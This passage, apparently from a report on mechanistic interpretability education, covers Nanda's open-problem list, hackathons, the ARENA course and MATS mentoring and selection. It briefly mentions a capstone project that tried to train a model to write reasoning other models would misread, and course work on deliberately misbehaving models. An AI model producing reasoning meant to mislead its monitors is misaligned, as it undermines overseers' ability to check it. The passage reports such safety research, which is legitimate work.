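$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by 113. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle does it automatically.

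For $a = 70$, $b = 60$ and $k = 1$, the cosine and sine are −0.7312 and −0.6821 for 70, and −0.9811 and −0.1934 for 60. The identities give

$$\cos(w \cdot 130) = 0.7174 - 0.1319 = 0.5855$$

$$\sin(w \cdot 130) = 0.6692 + 0.1414 = 0.8106$$

These are also the cosine and sine for 17, so the answer 17 gets a score of 1. But its neighbour 18 gets 0.9985, and a little noise could easily reverse such a small difference. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. Suppose it uses 14, 35 and 41:

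| Answer $c$ | $k = 14$ | $k = 35$ | $k = 41$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.306 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.827 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 looks almost as good as 17, but frequency 35 rules out 25. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

Nanda used ablation to test whether the network used the formula or he had imposed it on the network himself. When he removed everything the explanation implied was irrelevant, performance sometimes improved. The explanation also accounts for grokking. The circular method develops gradually during the long period when nothing seems to be happening, but the memorised answers interfere with it. Performance on new pairs jumps only when the network gets rid of those answers.

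A beginner can change one thing and see what happens. One problem rated A replaces addition with subtraction. The identity for $\cos(w(a-b))$ differs from the one for addition only in the plus sign before its second term, so a reader could predict that the network will use the same circle with that sign flipped. To test this, they would train the network, look for a few strong frequencies in the input vectors, remove all the others and check whether it still gets the right answers. Other problems change the activation function, replace the transformer with a plain MLP, or train one network on addition and subtraction to see whether the two share a circuit. Five-digit addition is rated B. A toy network learns it in separate jumps, one for each digit, and Nanda listed why as an open question.

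He doubted that the trigonometry would turn up in unrelated tasks, and he was less excited about this area than about some of the others. He recommended it mainly because a beginner can practise forming and testing explanations where wrong ones are easy to spot.

### How many problems people worked on

When the play-money prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) opened on 20 July 2023, only 12 problems had any existing work listed, about 3.5% of the 339 rows. The market was to pay out according to the share with work dating from before January 2025. Traders at one point estimated this share at 23%, or about 78 problems.

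The surviving Coda version doesn't come close to that. Its latest dated note is from April 2024, and 13 problems carry an "existing work" label. People seem to have kept the original spreadsheet more up to date. By September 2025, it linked to finished or related work on 19 of its first 98 problems, while Coda had labels on only nine of those. Coda's other four labels are on problems further down the list. Together, the two versions show work on at least 23 problems, or about 7%.

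The work is spread very unevenly. The spreadsheet lists work on none of the 23 problems on toy language models, six of the 38 on circuits in the wild and 11 of the 33 algorithmic problems. Difficulty seems to matter even more than topic. Among the first 98 problems, eight of the 13 with a plain A grade have work listed, compared with only 11 of the other 85. One would expect this pattern if beginners with a few spare weeks were doing most of the work, although easy problems also attract experienced people who want a quick result.

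Some of this work does not solve the problem it is listed under. For modular subtraction, someone linked a project they believe is a partial solution. Another note links to a paper that "may tackle" the problem. Two rows link to the same explanation of how transformers add, and one row has links that seem to belong to a neighbouring problem.

### What the spreadsheet misses

The spreadsheet listed a piece of work only if someone reported it in a comment and the maintainer approved it. One problem is to build on Arthur Conmy's work on finding circuits automatically. Conmy and his co-authors published ACDC in 2023, but the surviving Coda version lists no work under that problem.

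ACDC also shows that a published answer to a listed problem isn't necessarily a result of the list. Conmy was already doing the research when Nanda wrote the problem, and his paper credits REMIX. The same could be true of the factual recall problem, for which the spreadsheet links to a 2023 paper. Nanda tells readers to start that problem from ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a language model. Other people were already working on ROME, including a team at a hackathon in November 2022, a month before the list came out.

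The sign-ups for individual problems are better evidence that people used the list. In January 2024, someone signed up for a problem about a circuit that closes brackets in code, as part of an AI safety course by BlueDot. That May, a student chose a problem about Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, for a bachelor's thesis. But signing up did not guarantee finishing. In April 2023, Kunvar signed up for the question of whether dropout encourages features in a toy model to line up with single neurons, but the answer in the spreadsheet, a tentative yes, comes from a post by Lewis Smith.

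People outside AI safety groups also used the list. Calvin University, in Michigan, included it in the project reading for a course in spring 2023. One forum commenter had the impression that newcomers' projects very often came from the list, and that people did them mostly to build their skills.

If that is right, the spreadsheet could not have recorded most of the benefit. Nanda told readers to be happy if all they did was learn a lot, and said that a failed project was still "a big win" if they gained skills and experience. Someone who spent two weeks failing to understand a sorting network, and then did better on their next project, would count as a success by his standard, but the spreadsheet would show at most their name and a date.

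### Hackathons

Hackathons gave people a deadline and some feedback, which the list alone could not. The first interpretability hackathon took place in November 2022, shortly before the list came out, online and in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Nanda gave a 90-minute introductory talk. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports 147 sign-ups and 25 entries from about 70 people. Participants rated one another's work, and then Nanda and Esben Kran, one of the organisers, chose four winners. The organisers gave out $2,200 in prizes.

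The passages that tools like Neuroscope show for a neuron are often long, and it is hard to tell which words activate it. Alex Foote's entry was a program that removed words until it had the shortest text that still activated the neuron, then used another language model to swap in likely alternatives. For example, one neuron's activation on a figure reference from a scientific article fell from 2.90 to 0.04 without the punctuation at the start.

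Nanda loved the idea, which he had not thought of himself, but he found a mistake. Foote had been changing text that came after the word where a neuron's activation peaked. GPT-style models read from left to right, so later words cannot affect that activation, and Foote learned nothing from those changes. A beginner working alone could easily miss this mistake, which someone who knows the architecture can point out in a sentence. A version of Foote's idea also appears in Nanda's list, as an A problem.

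Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil followed up on the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. They tried several ways of ablating the main heads and saw similar backup behaviour each time, so the behaviour was not a side effect of one kind of ablation. They also found heads that compensate when the backups fail. Nanda liked that discovery best, but he wanted to know why the heads react as they do, which the team had not worked out.

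Another winning team tested ROME by editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit also affected unrelated text, so that the model continued "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The standard test for side effects had missed this, so the team proposed a stricter one. The remaining winners looked for human concepts in a network that plays Connect Four. Nanda thought their idea was original but that they had not made much progress.

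These are good results for a weekend, but they are the best four of 25. The event's effect on people's careers is less clear. In a survey afterwards, participants' average estimate of their chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. Only 28 people answered, probably the keener ones, and on average they already thought it more likely than not.

Alignment Jam (2023) ran the next interpretability hackathon over a weekend in January and sent participants to Nanda's list for ideas. The event received 15 entries, and some clearly used his tools. One team extended Neuroscope to show a whole layer at once. Another studied a task that one of the toy SoLU models usually gets right, and found cases where the model fails.

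In the best-known entry, a team found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large for predicting the word "an". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate that the next word begins with a vowel sound, so the neuron is a small example of the model planning ahead. The team found it by applying activation patching to individual neurons, which Nanda had not seen anyone do seriously before. He found the patching results convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker. Calvin University had the write-up on its reading list that spring.

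At least two projects in the spreadsheet have similar origins. One describes a preliminary circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose gendered pronouns, and its authors posted it on the site that hosted the January event. The other, from a later hackathon, examined how a model continues sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or "Monday, Tuesday". Its author found that several of these tasks share components, including an attention head that outputs the next item, but called the work "rushed and crude".

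Even these projects can't be credited to the list alone. The hackathons also provided starter code, teammates, a deadline and Nanda's comments, and the January event had its own project ideas. Participants submitted 25 entries to the November event, before the list existed. People were ready to take part without the list, though it probably helped them choose a topic.

### Prize challenges and online groups

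Nanda chose his problems because they looked solvable, so solving them is little evidence of how well interpretability works on a network that nobody picked for the purpose. In two prize challenges meant to test this, entrants had to examine a trained network and work out the hidden rule behind its training labels. The organiser argued that a solution would be one of the first clear cases of using mechanistic interpretability to solve a problem that had not been chosen to suit the method.

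Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, according to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. They explained how one of the networks worked but argued that nobody could practically recover the exact rule from it. Nanda had added $500 to the prize for each challenge, and at the winners' request he and the organiser gave a total of $1,500 to AI Safety Support, a charity. The winners weren't typical of the list's readers, since Hobbhahn had given Nanda feedback on the list before it came out.

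Nanda pointed readers who wanted company between events to a mechanistic interpretability server on the chat service Discord, and to a more active one run by EleutherAI, an open research group. He admitted that finding a mentor was hard and that he had little capacity to mentor people himself, so he suggested writing to researchers, especially junior ones such as PhD students at the reader's own university. This advice favours people already at a university with someone in the field.

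### Out of date by 2024

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the list saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. The list's main gap was sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the areas he found most interesting. They changed the superposition problems more than any others on the list. He hoped to write a second version one day.

Apollo Research, an AI safety group, called the list "very useful for people breaking into the field" but thought many of its ideas had become dated. It published its own project ideas about a year and a half after Nanda's list, and Sharkey and colleagues followed with their broader review in 2025.

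Some newcomers still used the old list after Nanda's note. At least five people signed up for problems in its spreadsheet, the last in May 2025. That person chose to study how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two, a problem that still had no work listed after more than two years.

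## What the ARENA course teaches and where its participants go

Nanda wrote his list of 200 problems for people who could already load a model and patch its activations. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches those skills. It is a four-to-six-week in-person course in London, and its exercises are free online. Its organisers want to prepare people for technical jobs in AI safety generally, so interpretability is only one of its subjects.

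### Where the course came from

Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and Redwood's MLAB bootcamp inspired much of ARENA's first run. O'Rourke and McDougall built the curriculum for the second run, in 2023, from the same two sources and feedback on the first run. As in MLAB, participants write code in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand, and spend little time reading.

Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, first learned about the indirect object circuit from a talk at the second MLAB. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he explains how he turns a paper like the one on that circuit into exercises. He spends an intense weekend reproducing the main results and writes explanations to himself as he goes. Then he divides his code into pieces that each test one idea, and students write those pieces. Places where he got stuck often become hints. He also credits Nanda, whose tutorial notebooks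 were the basis for several of the interpretability sections.

### From building a transformer to finding a circuit

Participants begin the interpretability chapter by building a transformer from scratch, training it and generating text from it. Afterwards they can write out the attention calculation themselves, which helps them understand how the software they use later works.

They then use Nanda's TransformerLens library to study models that other people have trained. They learn to save a model's activations, plot where each head attends, and attach hooks, which are short functions that run at chosen points inside the model and can change the activations there. After this part, participants can find induction heads and ablate them.

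The next set of exercises follows Wang and colleagues' study of the John and Mary sentences. Path patching has many variations, some complicated, so McDougall starts with the simplest, the direct route from one component to the end of the model. Participants then work towards the study's main results. By the end they have worked through a whole circuit analysis, and ARENA suggests trying the method on another circuit as a final project.

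The superposition exercises come mostly from Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. Participants study a toy model that has to store several features in fewer dimensions, and they calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets. Let $W_i$ be the vector that the model uses for feature $i$, and let $\hat{W}_i$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

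A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimension to itself and scores 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions share one dimension, so they score 1/2 each. Five features spread evenly round a circle share two dimensions and score 2/5 each. Anthropic's notebook did this calculation inside a plotting function, and McDougall made it a separate exercise because he thought students should understand it.

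Participants then apply a sparse autoencoder to the toy model, where they know which features it should recover. After that, they explore one trained on a language model, where nobody knows the full set of correct features.

McDougall enlarged the chapter in early 2026, as he describes in *New ARENA material*. One new set of exercises covers linear probes, simple classifiers meant to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. In another, participants write their own code for attribution graphs, which map how features in different layers influence one another. In one exercise from a separate new chapter, participants work out why an experiment failed.

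### A worked exercise: scoring heads for induction

To find induction heads, participants feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The model can predict only the second 50, which it does by attending to the first 50.

A shorter sequence shows where a head should look. In "cat seven blue run cat seven blue run", the second "cat" is at position 5. The first "cat" is at position 1, and the token after it, "seven", is at position 2. At position 5, an induction head should therefore attend three positions back, which is one less than the length of the sequence. With 50 tokens, it should attend 49 positions back. The head's score is the average weight it puts there during the second copy:

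$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} A_{i,\,i-49}$$

As before, $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. These entries form a diagonal stripe on a plot of the attention weights. arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial companion to the course, describes the score in terms of this stripe.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the right position for 40 of the 50 tokens and 0.4 for the other 10. Its score is (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4) / 50, or 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position so far would score about 0.014. A head that always attends to the previous token would score close to zero, and so would a duplicate token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, 50 positions back. The sample code in *Induction heads* counts any head that scores above 0.4 as an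 induction head.

A high score is good evidence because random tokens leave few other explanations. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the chance of any repeat among the original 50 is only about 2%. Nearly every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier match. "Seven" has no connection with "cat" except that it came after "cat" the first time. A head that keeps finding the right token is presumably using that earlier order.

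It could also be a head that looks 49 positions back whatever the text contains. A participant can check this by repeating a sequence of 30 tokens, in which case a real induction head should look 29 positions back.

Even then, the score only measures where the head attends, not whether it copies that token or whether the model's prediction depends on the head. For this reason, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another unofficial guide, treats attention patterns only as clues. Because the residual stream is a sum, a participant can calculate how much each head adds to the right token's logit. They can also ablate the head, or check its weights as Elhage and colleagues did.

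The test sequence is also much simpler than ordinary text, where a common word may have dozens of earlier copies, each followed by something different. In *Not induction heads created equal*, Saanum (2025) found that induction heads generally use the words before the current token to choose between earlier copies. The score can't detect this because the preceding tokens also match in a sequence repeated exactly, so a head that compares one token can score the same as one that compares several. Saanum also gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times, and found that induction heads in the same layer divided their attention among the copies differently.

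### Interpretability's share of the course

In the second run, transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 24 taught days. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much. They saw good reasons to teach the subject, but thought it was popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it. They wanted to produce similar material for other areas of AI safety.

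Since ARENA's fourth run, in September 2024, one of the four taught weeks has covered interpretability. Another, added in that run, covers testing language models for dangerous abilities and other safety problems. The other two cover the basics of neural networks, which participants can skip, and reinforcement learning. The fifth week is for projects.

The share may have fallen further in 2026, because the interpretability week now includes other subjects. For the ninth run, in October, ARENA planned to use part of that week for step-by-step reasoning in language models and for models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The main topics listed for the week included induction heads and the indirect object circuit, but no longer superposition or sparse autoencoders. Superposition was still an optional exercise.

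Participants disagree on whether they want less interpretability in the course. It was the favourite part for 15 of the 29 people in January 2026 and for nine of 26 that summer, when it was again the most popular choice. Some participants in 2025 wanted two weeks of it. In summer 2026, several found the pace too fast, and some said they and others had got through only about half of the material. One asked whether ARENA should teach less interpretability, given changing priorities in industry.

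### The cohorts

The table gives the number of participants in each run, how much they enjoyed it and what jobs they had lined up by the end. It leaves out the third run, in January 2024, which had 11 participants.

| Run | Dates | Participants | Enjoyment (out of 10) | Jobs by the end of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | at least 16 | no overall score | 1 hired by OpenAI soon afterwards |
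| 4.0 | 2 Sept–4 Oct 2024 | 33 | 9.1 | 4 full-time safety jobs |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 | 9.3 | 8 confirmed offers, most of them from before the course |
| 6.0 | 1 Sept–3 Oct 2025 | 27 | 8.9 | 4 confirmed offers |
| 7.0 | 5 Jan–6 Feb 2026 | 29 | 9.7 | no confirmed offers listed; 4 people in hiring processes |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 26 | 8.8 | 6 confirmed offers, all from before the course; 6 other people in hiring processes |

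The figure for the second run is how many people answered its exit survey. ARENA gave the sixth run's score as 8.9, but the report on the seventh run lists it as 8.7. A ninth run, with about 30 places, was due to end on 6 November 2026.

ARENA counts jobs in AI safety as a whole, so its reports don't show how many participants went into interpretability. It says some alumni have gone on to the mentoring program MATS, but not how many. O'Rourke and McDougall picked out four final projects from 2023 as impressive, and three of them examined the inside of a model. One team investigated why a maze-solving network tended to pursue the wrong goal. Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the indirect object circuit, mentored another team, which traced how information moves through a language model.

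These projects are limited to what someone can do in a week. *ARENA 6.0 Capstone* (Baroni and Baker, 2025) describes two participants' attempt to train a model to write reasoning that other models would misread. They fell short, partly because they had only five days and were new to reinforcement learning.

### What the ratings and job counts can show

The enjoyment scores don't track job outcomes. The seventh run has the highest score and no confirmed job offers. The eighth has a lower score and six offers, but ARENA had no role in getting them. Discomfort may have lowered the eighth run's score, since participants stayed 40 minutes from the office in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

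Participants also rate their own skills before and after the course. In ARENA's spring 2025 run, their average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, and in finding circuits from 4.0 to 8.0, but nobody tested whether they could find a circuit they hadn't seen before. In summer 2026, confidence in finding circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9, even though some participants had covered only half of the interpretability material. Self-ratings can also understate progress. Some participants in the sixth run said they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't known how much they had to learn. O'Rourke and McDougall had wanted to judge final projects on originality, depth of understanding and whether others could replicate them, which would have been a better test.

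Job counts have the opposite problem, because ARENA collects most of its data on the last day. From the fourth run to the eighth, it lists 22 confirmed jobs among 143 participants. At least 11 of those people had offers before they arrived, so at most 11 participants, or 8%, could have found a job through the course by the time it ended. Many more were applying or planning to apply, and some of them surely succeeded later. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to ask the 2023 participants after about six months whether ARENA had helped them get hired, which would be much more useful than a count on the last day.

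One reader of the report on the fourth run asked how four people had completed entire hiring processes in about four weeks, and what would have happened without ARENA. The second question is hard to answer because the course selects its participants so carefully. In 2026, 571 people applied for the summer run and 26 completed it, eight of whom already had safety jobs or fellowships or were doing similar work. People like this might have done well anyway. ARENA credits itself with starting two of the hiring processes that summer and one in the previous run. These cases are better evidence of an effect than the total number of jobs, though participants reported them themselves.

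The course may still have been useful to participants who already had job offers. In spring 2025, most of these participants attended largely because they expected the material to help them do the work.

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn everything alone. Their average answers range from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks. For the interpretability week, the average was 3.7 weeks in 2024 and 2.4 in summer 2026. Taken literally, the estimates for the whole course mean that it saves each person about five weeks. But one participant in the summer 2026 run said its main benefit was that it provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without ARENA, someone like that would probably have learned much less.

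### Grants and cost

Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £245,895 in 2024. A reader of the report on the fourth run assumed that the grant had paid for that run, which fits the timing, since the grant was made in July and the course began in September. Divided among 33 participants, the grant comes to about £7,450 each. The cost per participant could be higher if ARENA had other funding, or lower if some of the grant went to other work. ARENA covers travel and accommodation but pays no stipend, so participants lose up to five weeks' earnings.

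Another reader doubted that, compared with a hackathon, five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for someone to find out that AI safety wasn't for them. ARENA replied that it costs less per person than other safety programs because it pays no stipends, and that participants get weeks of training as well as a test of whether the work suits them.

The next grant was for £817,200 (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). The cost per participant can't be reliably calculated from it because it isn't clear which runs it covered. ARENA includes the January 2026 run in its "2025 grant period" but doesn't list the others. It also spent part of that period on new exercises and a website, which benefit people who don't attend the course in London.

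### Learning from the free materials alone

ARENA says it publishes resources for independent study because far more people apply than it can accept. The exercises and solutions are on GitHub, and ARENA runs a Slack group for people studying alone, which had more than 300 members in 2023. That year, ARENA also offered a virtual program alongside its third run (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*).

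Other organisations teach from the materials too. ML4Good, another training program, asked to use parts of them in 2023. BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* is an online unit with core exercises on building a transformer and finding induction heads, and optional material on the indirect object circuit. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is modelled on ARENA's monthly challenges, in which people work out what algorithm a small network has learned.

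Nobody seems to know how many people finish the course alone or go on to do research. In the blog post *ARENA learning experience*, one learner reports spending 42.7 hours on the materials and skipping at least one exercise. Participants in the 2023 course had at least 240 hours. The same learner needed about eight hours for Hilton's exercise on finding induction heads in GPT-2, and wrote in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* that most of this time was spent on ARENA's explanations and code. So the materials can teach a specific skill to someone without a teacher, although people who publish their study logs are probably more persistent than most.

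After the sixth run, ARENA acknowledged that it had put most of its effort into the in-person course and had only made the materials available to everyone else. It decided to devote more resources to people studying elsewhere, and in 2026 it launched its new website, which has a study planner and a chatbot that can answer questions about the exercises.

McDougall used to tell people to write the code without an AI assistant so that they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications in attention. He now suggests that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He still thinks the course offers things that a paper and a coding agent don't, including tested code and practice at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

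A reader of his 2026 announcement had started the course, stalled and taken a long break, but the new exercises made them want to go back.

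## Interpretability research under MATS mentors, 2022 to 2026

ARENA participants mostly reproduce existing results, while MATS participants have a mentor and about three months to find something new. MATS recommends bootcamps such as ARENA to applicants who need stronger technical skills. Nanda is a MATS mentor, and McDougall, Conmy and Jay Bailey all took part in his stream. Bailey also made the spreadsheet of Nanda's 200 problems.

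### The research phase and the extension

The MATS program started in late 2021 as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and is now called "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". It covers AI safety as a whole, including policy and, since 2026, biosecurity. Applicants choose which streams to apply to, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

Trainees work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact on Slack. ARENA offers no stipend, but MATS promised each trainee $19,200 for winter 2027, along with $24,000 for computing and free housing and food.

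Most trainees also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stalled projects. Mentors have a say in who continues after the program, so trainees may not want to tell them that something is going badly. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) gave this as one reason for providing support from people who did not evaluate the trainees.

Halfway through, trainees have usually written a research plan that explains which AI risk their project addresses and how it could help. At the end they present their results. In summer 2023 everyone gave a ten-minute talk. By summer 2025 the cohort had grown too large for that, so ten trainees gave talks and everyone showed a poster.

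Trainees can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and mentoring. MATS (2026) told applicants that about 75% of trainees do so, and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend in the program. MATS papers may therefore represent a year's work. MATS reported that 75% of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension published their results, counting forum posts and code as publications.

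### The cohorts and interpretability's share of them

| Cohort | Trainees | Mentors | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | not given |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | about 20% of final projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 52% of presentations (37% mechanistic) |
| Summer 2024 | not given | not given | 35% of research (planned) |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | not given |
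| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | not given |

MATS describes its summer 2022 cohort as its first full-scale one (*Summer 2022*) and its summer 2026 cohort as its largest so far (*Summer 2026*). It started its first autumn cohort in September 2026, moving from two cohorts a year to three (MATS, 2026).

The percentages come from different kinds of count, so only some are comparable. Mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth of projects in summer 2023 to 37% of talks the following winter. Nanda's stream, which had 10 of that winter's 63 trainees, was a large part of this. MATS decided the subject was over-represented and planned to shift places towards testing models for dangerous abilities, supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do. By a third count, interpretability of all kinds made up 44% of trainees' research that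 winter, and MATS intended to reduce this to 35% in summer 2024.

MATS divides later cohorts into broad tracks, and its empirical research track combines interpretability with several other subjects. A smaller share of trainees working on mechanistic interpretability would not necessarily mean fewer people. If only a fifth of the summer 2026 trainees worked on it, that would still be 24 people, about as many as in winter 2023–24.

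### Who gets in

In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) for a month of online training, and 60 of them went on to the research phase. Mentors chose their own trainees, usually by setting demanding questions or tasks, and one mentor took nobody because no application was good enough. Each mentor still reviewed applications independently in the spring 2025 round.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, which is within the 4–7% that MATS gives as its usual acceptance rate. The review was fully central for the first time, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several years of applications, describes it in detail. A language model graded the initial application forms, then scored the remaining applicants on research, technical and personal skills. The top 600 or so could apply to particular streams, whose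 mentors ranked them.

The process for winter 2027 was similar. All applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who passed the first stage then took one or two more assessments of their research judgement and technical skills. The coding assessment took three to five hours. Mentors could add interviews and work tests, and MATS matched applicants to streams using rankings from both applicants and mentors.

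Selection on this scale has to rely on quick measures, and the 2026 analysis suggests that these don't predict much about how participants later perform. One measure was a general programming test run by the company CodeSignal. Its scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But among admitted applicants, the correlation between scores and mentors' later ratings was about zero. The pattern held across three cohorts.

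Programming skill may still matter in research despite this result, because mentors could rate only the people they had admitted, most of whom were good programmers. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted trainees who took the test had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. It is hard to use a test to distinguish between people who all did well on it. The result does suggest that, among high scorers, test scores are a poor way to identify the better researchers.

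Everything in the application together explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2025–26. The analysis summarises this as at most about 25%, which is too low for summer 2025. The ratings are also a rough measure, because mentors scored trainees on four qualities but the scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. Average ratings barely changed from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, even though MATS had begun to centralise its selection by then.

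Publication record was the most consistent predictor across cohorts. Selection for interpretability streams put particular weight on mathematics and research skills, while selection for AI control streams put more weight on software engineering.

### Nanda's stream

Nanda runs his own selection, and the 2026 analysis excluded his stream from its comparisons between streams. He asks applicants to do a small research project. In his 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, he told them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. In winter 2023–24, the task was about 10 hours.

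Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. In it, the applicant picks a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up both clearly. Nanda judges applicants on their choice of problem, technical skill and scepticism about their own results. He accepts existing work but holds it to a higher standard.

MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of the general application unless a test or form explicitly allows it. Nanda, however, strongly recommends that his applicants use one, because he wants to see how they would work in practice. He supplied a 600,000-token file of papers, code and ARENA tutorials to give to the model. He holds applicants responsible for the quality of what they submit and rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

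In the 2025 round, about 32 people were to enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spent the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects lasting a few days, without a fixed curriculum. For the last two weeks, they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose about eight people, largely based on their sprint projects, for 12 weeks in Berkeley from January 2026. The sprint gave him better evidence of their research ability than an application form or coding test could.

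In Berkeley, each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets every pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some questions on Slack, but he expects people to work independently. He thinks a supervisor mainly contributes what researchers call taste, which includes knowing which problem to choose, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. These judgements take years to learn because researchers find out slowly whether they were right, but an experienced person can make them in minutes. This is why he can supervise several projects in a few hours a week. He once mentored nine people at the same time, and The Inside View's podcast interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* has a chapter on how this helped his own research.

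He advised trying the obvious method first when choosing a problem. Sparse autoencoders can be useful, but he warned that people easily waste effort on them when something simpler would work as well or better. He gave applicants a new list of suggested problems that matched his current interests, which had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Applicants could also propose their own topics.

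By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. MATS put his total at about 60 trainees by the summer 2026 round. His trainees found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests. They also published the first paper on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using sparse features that are easier to interpret.

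His four most recent cohorts had 33 members, including nine PhD students or recent PhDs in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. In summer 2025, five of his eight trainees had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. Some trainees, such as Conmy, had already published strong papers when they joined, so the stream's results can't all be credited to newcomers, although some newcomers did well.

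Seven former trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies by 2025. Conmy worked for Nanda at Google DeepMind and led its applied interpretability team. Two others led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, who trained under Nanda in winter 2023–24 and once maintained TransformerLens, leads a team there.

In that design, about three in four people in the exploration phase did not get through to Berkeley. Nanda warned that some find the competition very stressful. People who don't get through can still benefit. In the summer 2025 cohort, five found another MATS mentor as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten others turn their sprint projects into papers. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Bailey, who did not get through in winter 2022–23, later said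 the experience had helped him decide whether to pursue the field.

### Mentors who work more closely with trainees

Conmy now runs his own stream, which tests interpretability methods on practical safety problems. He meets his trainees as a group for an hour a week, often meets individuals separately, and helps with obstacles between meetings. He looks above all for people who carry out projects quickly. He enjoys being involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He also planned to interview participants in Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda could not take.

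Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the indirect object paper, offers more individual time. MATS's *Transluce* describes the stream at the research organisation he co-founded as "high-touch", with more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Trainees there build tools for interpreting and testing AI agents. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers take an approach closer to Nanda's. According to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, they meet trainees weekly but want fairly independent people who will choose and lead their own project.

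These differences seem typical of MATS. In summer 2023, about a quarter of trainees had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter either picked a project from a list or were assigned one. The rest were in between. About half said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the work.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder could separate the overlapping features that superposition produces. Hoagy Cunningham gives MATS as one of his affiliations, and according to the acknowledgements, the program greatly helped him. MATS lists the paper among its research. The project also had support from outside MATS. Two of the other authors had separate grants, and CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, provided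 EleutherAI with the computing for it. The work built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, a MATS mentor and one of the paper's authors.

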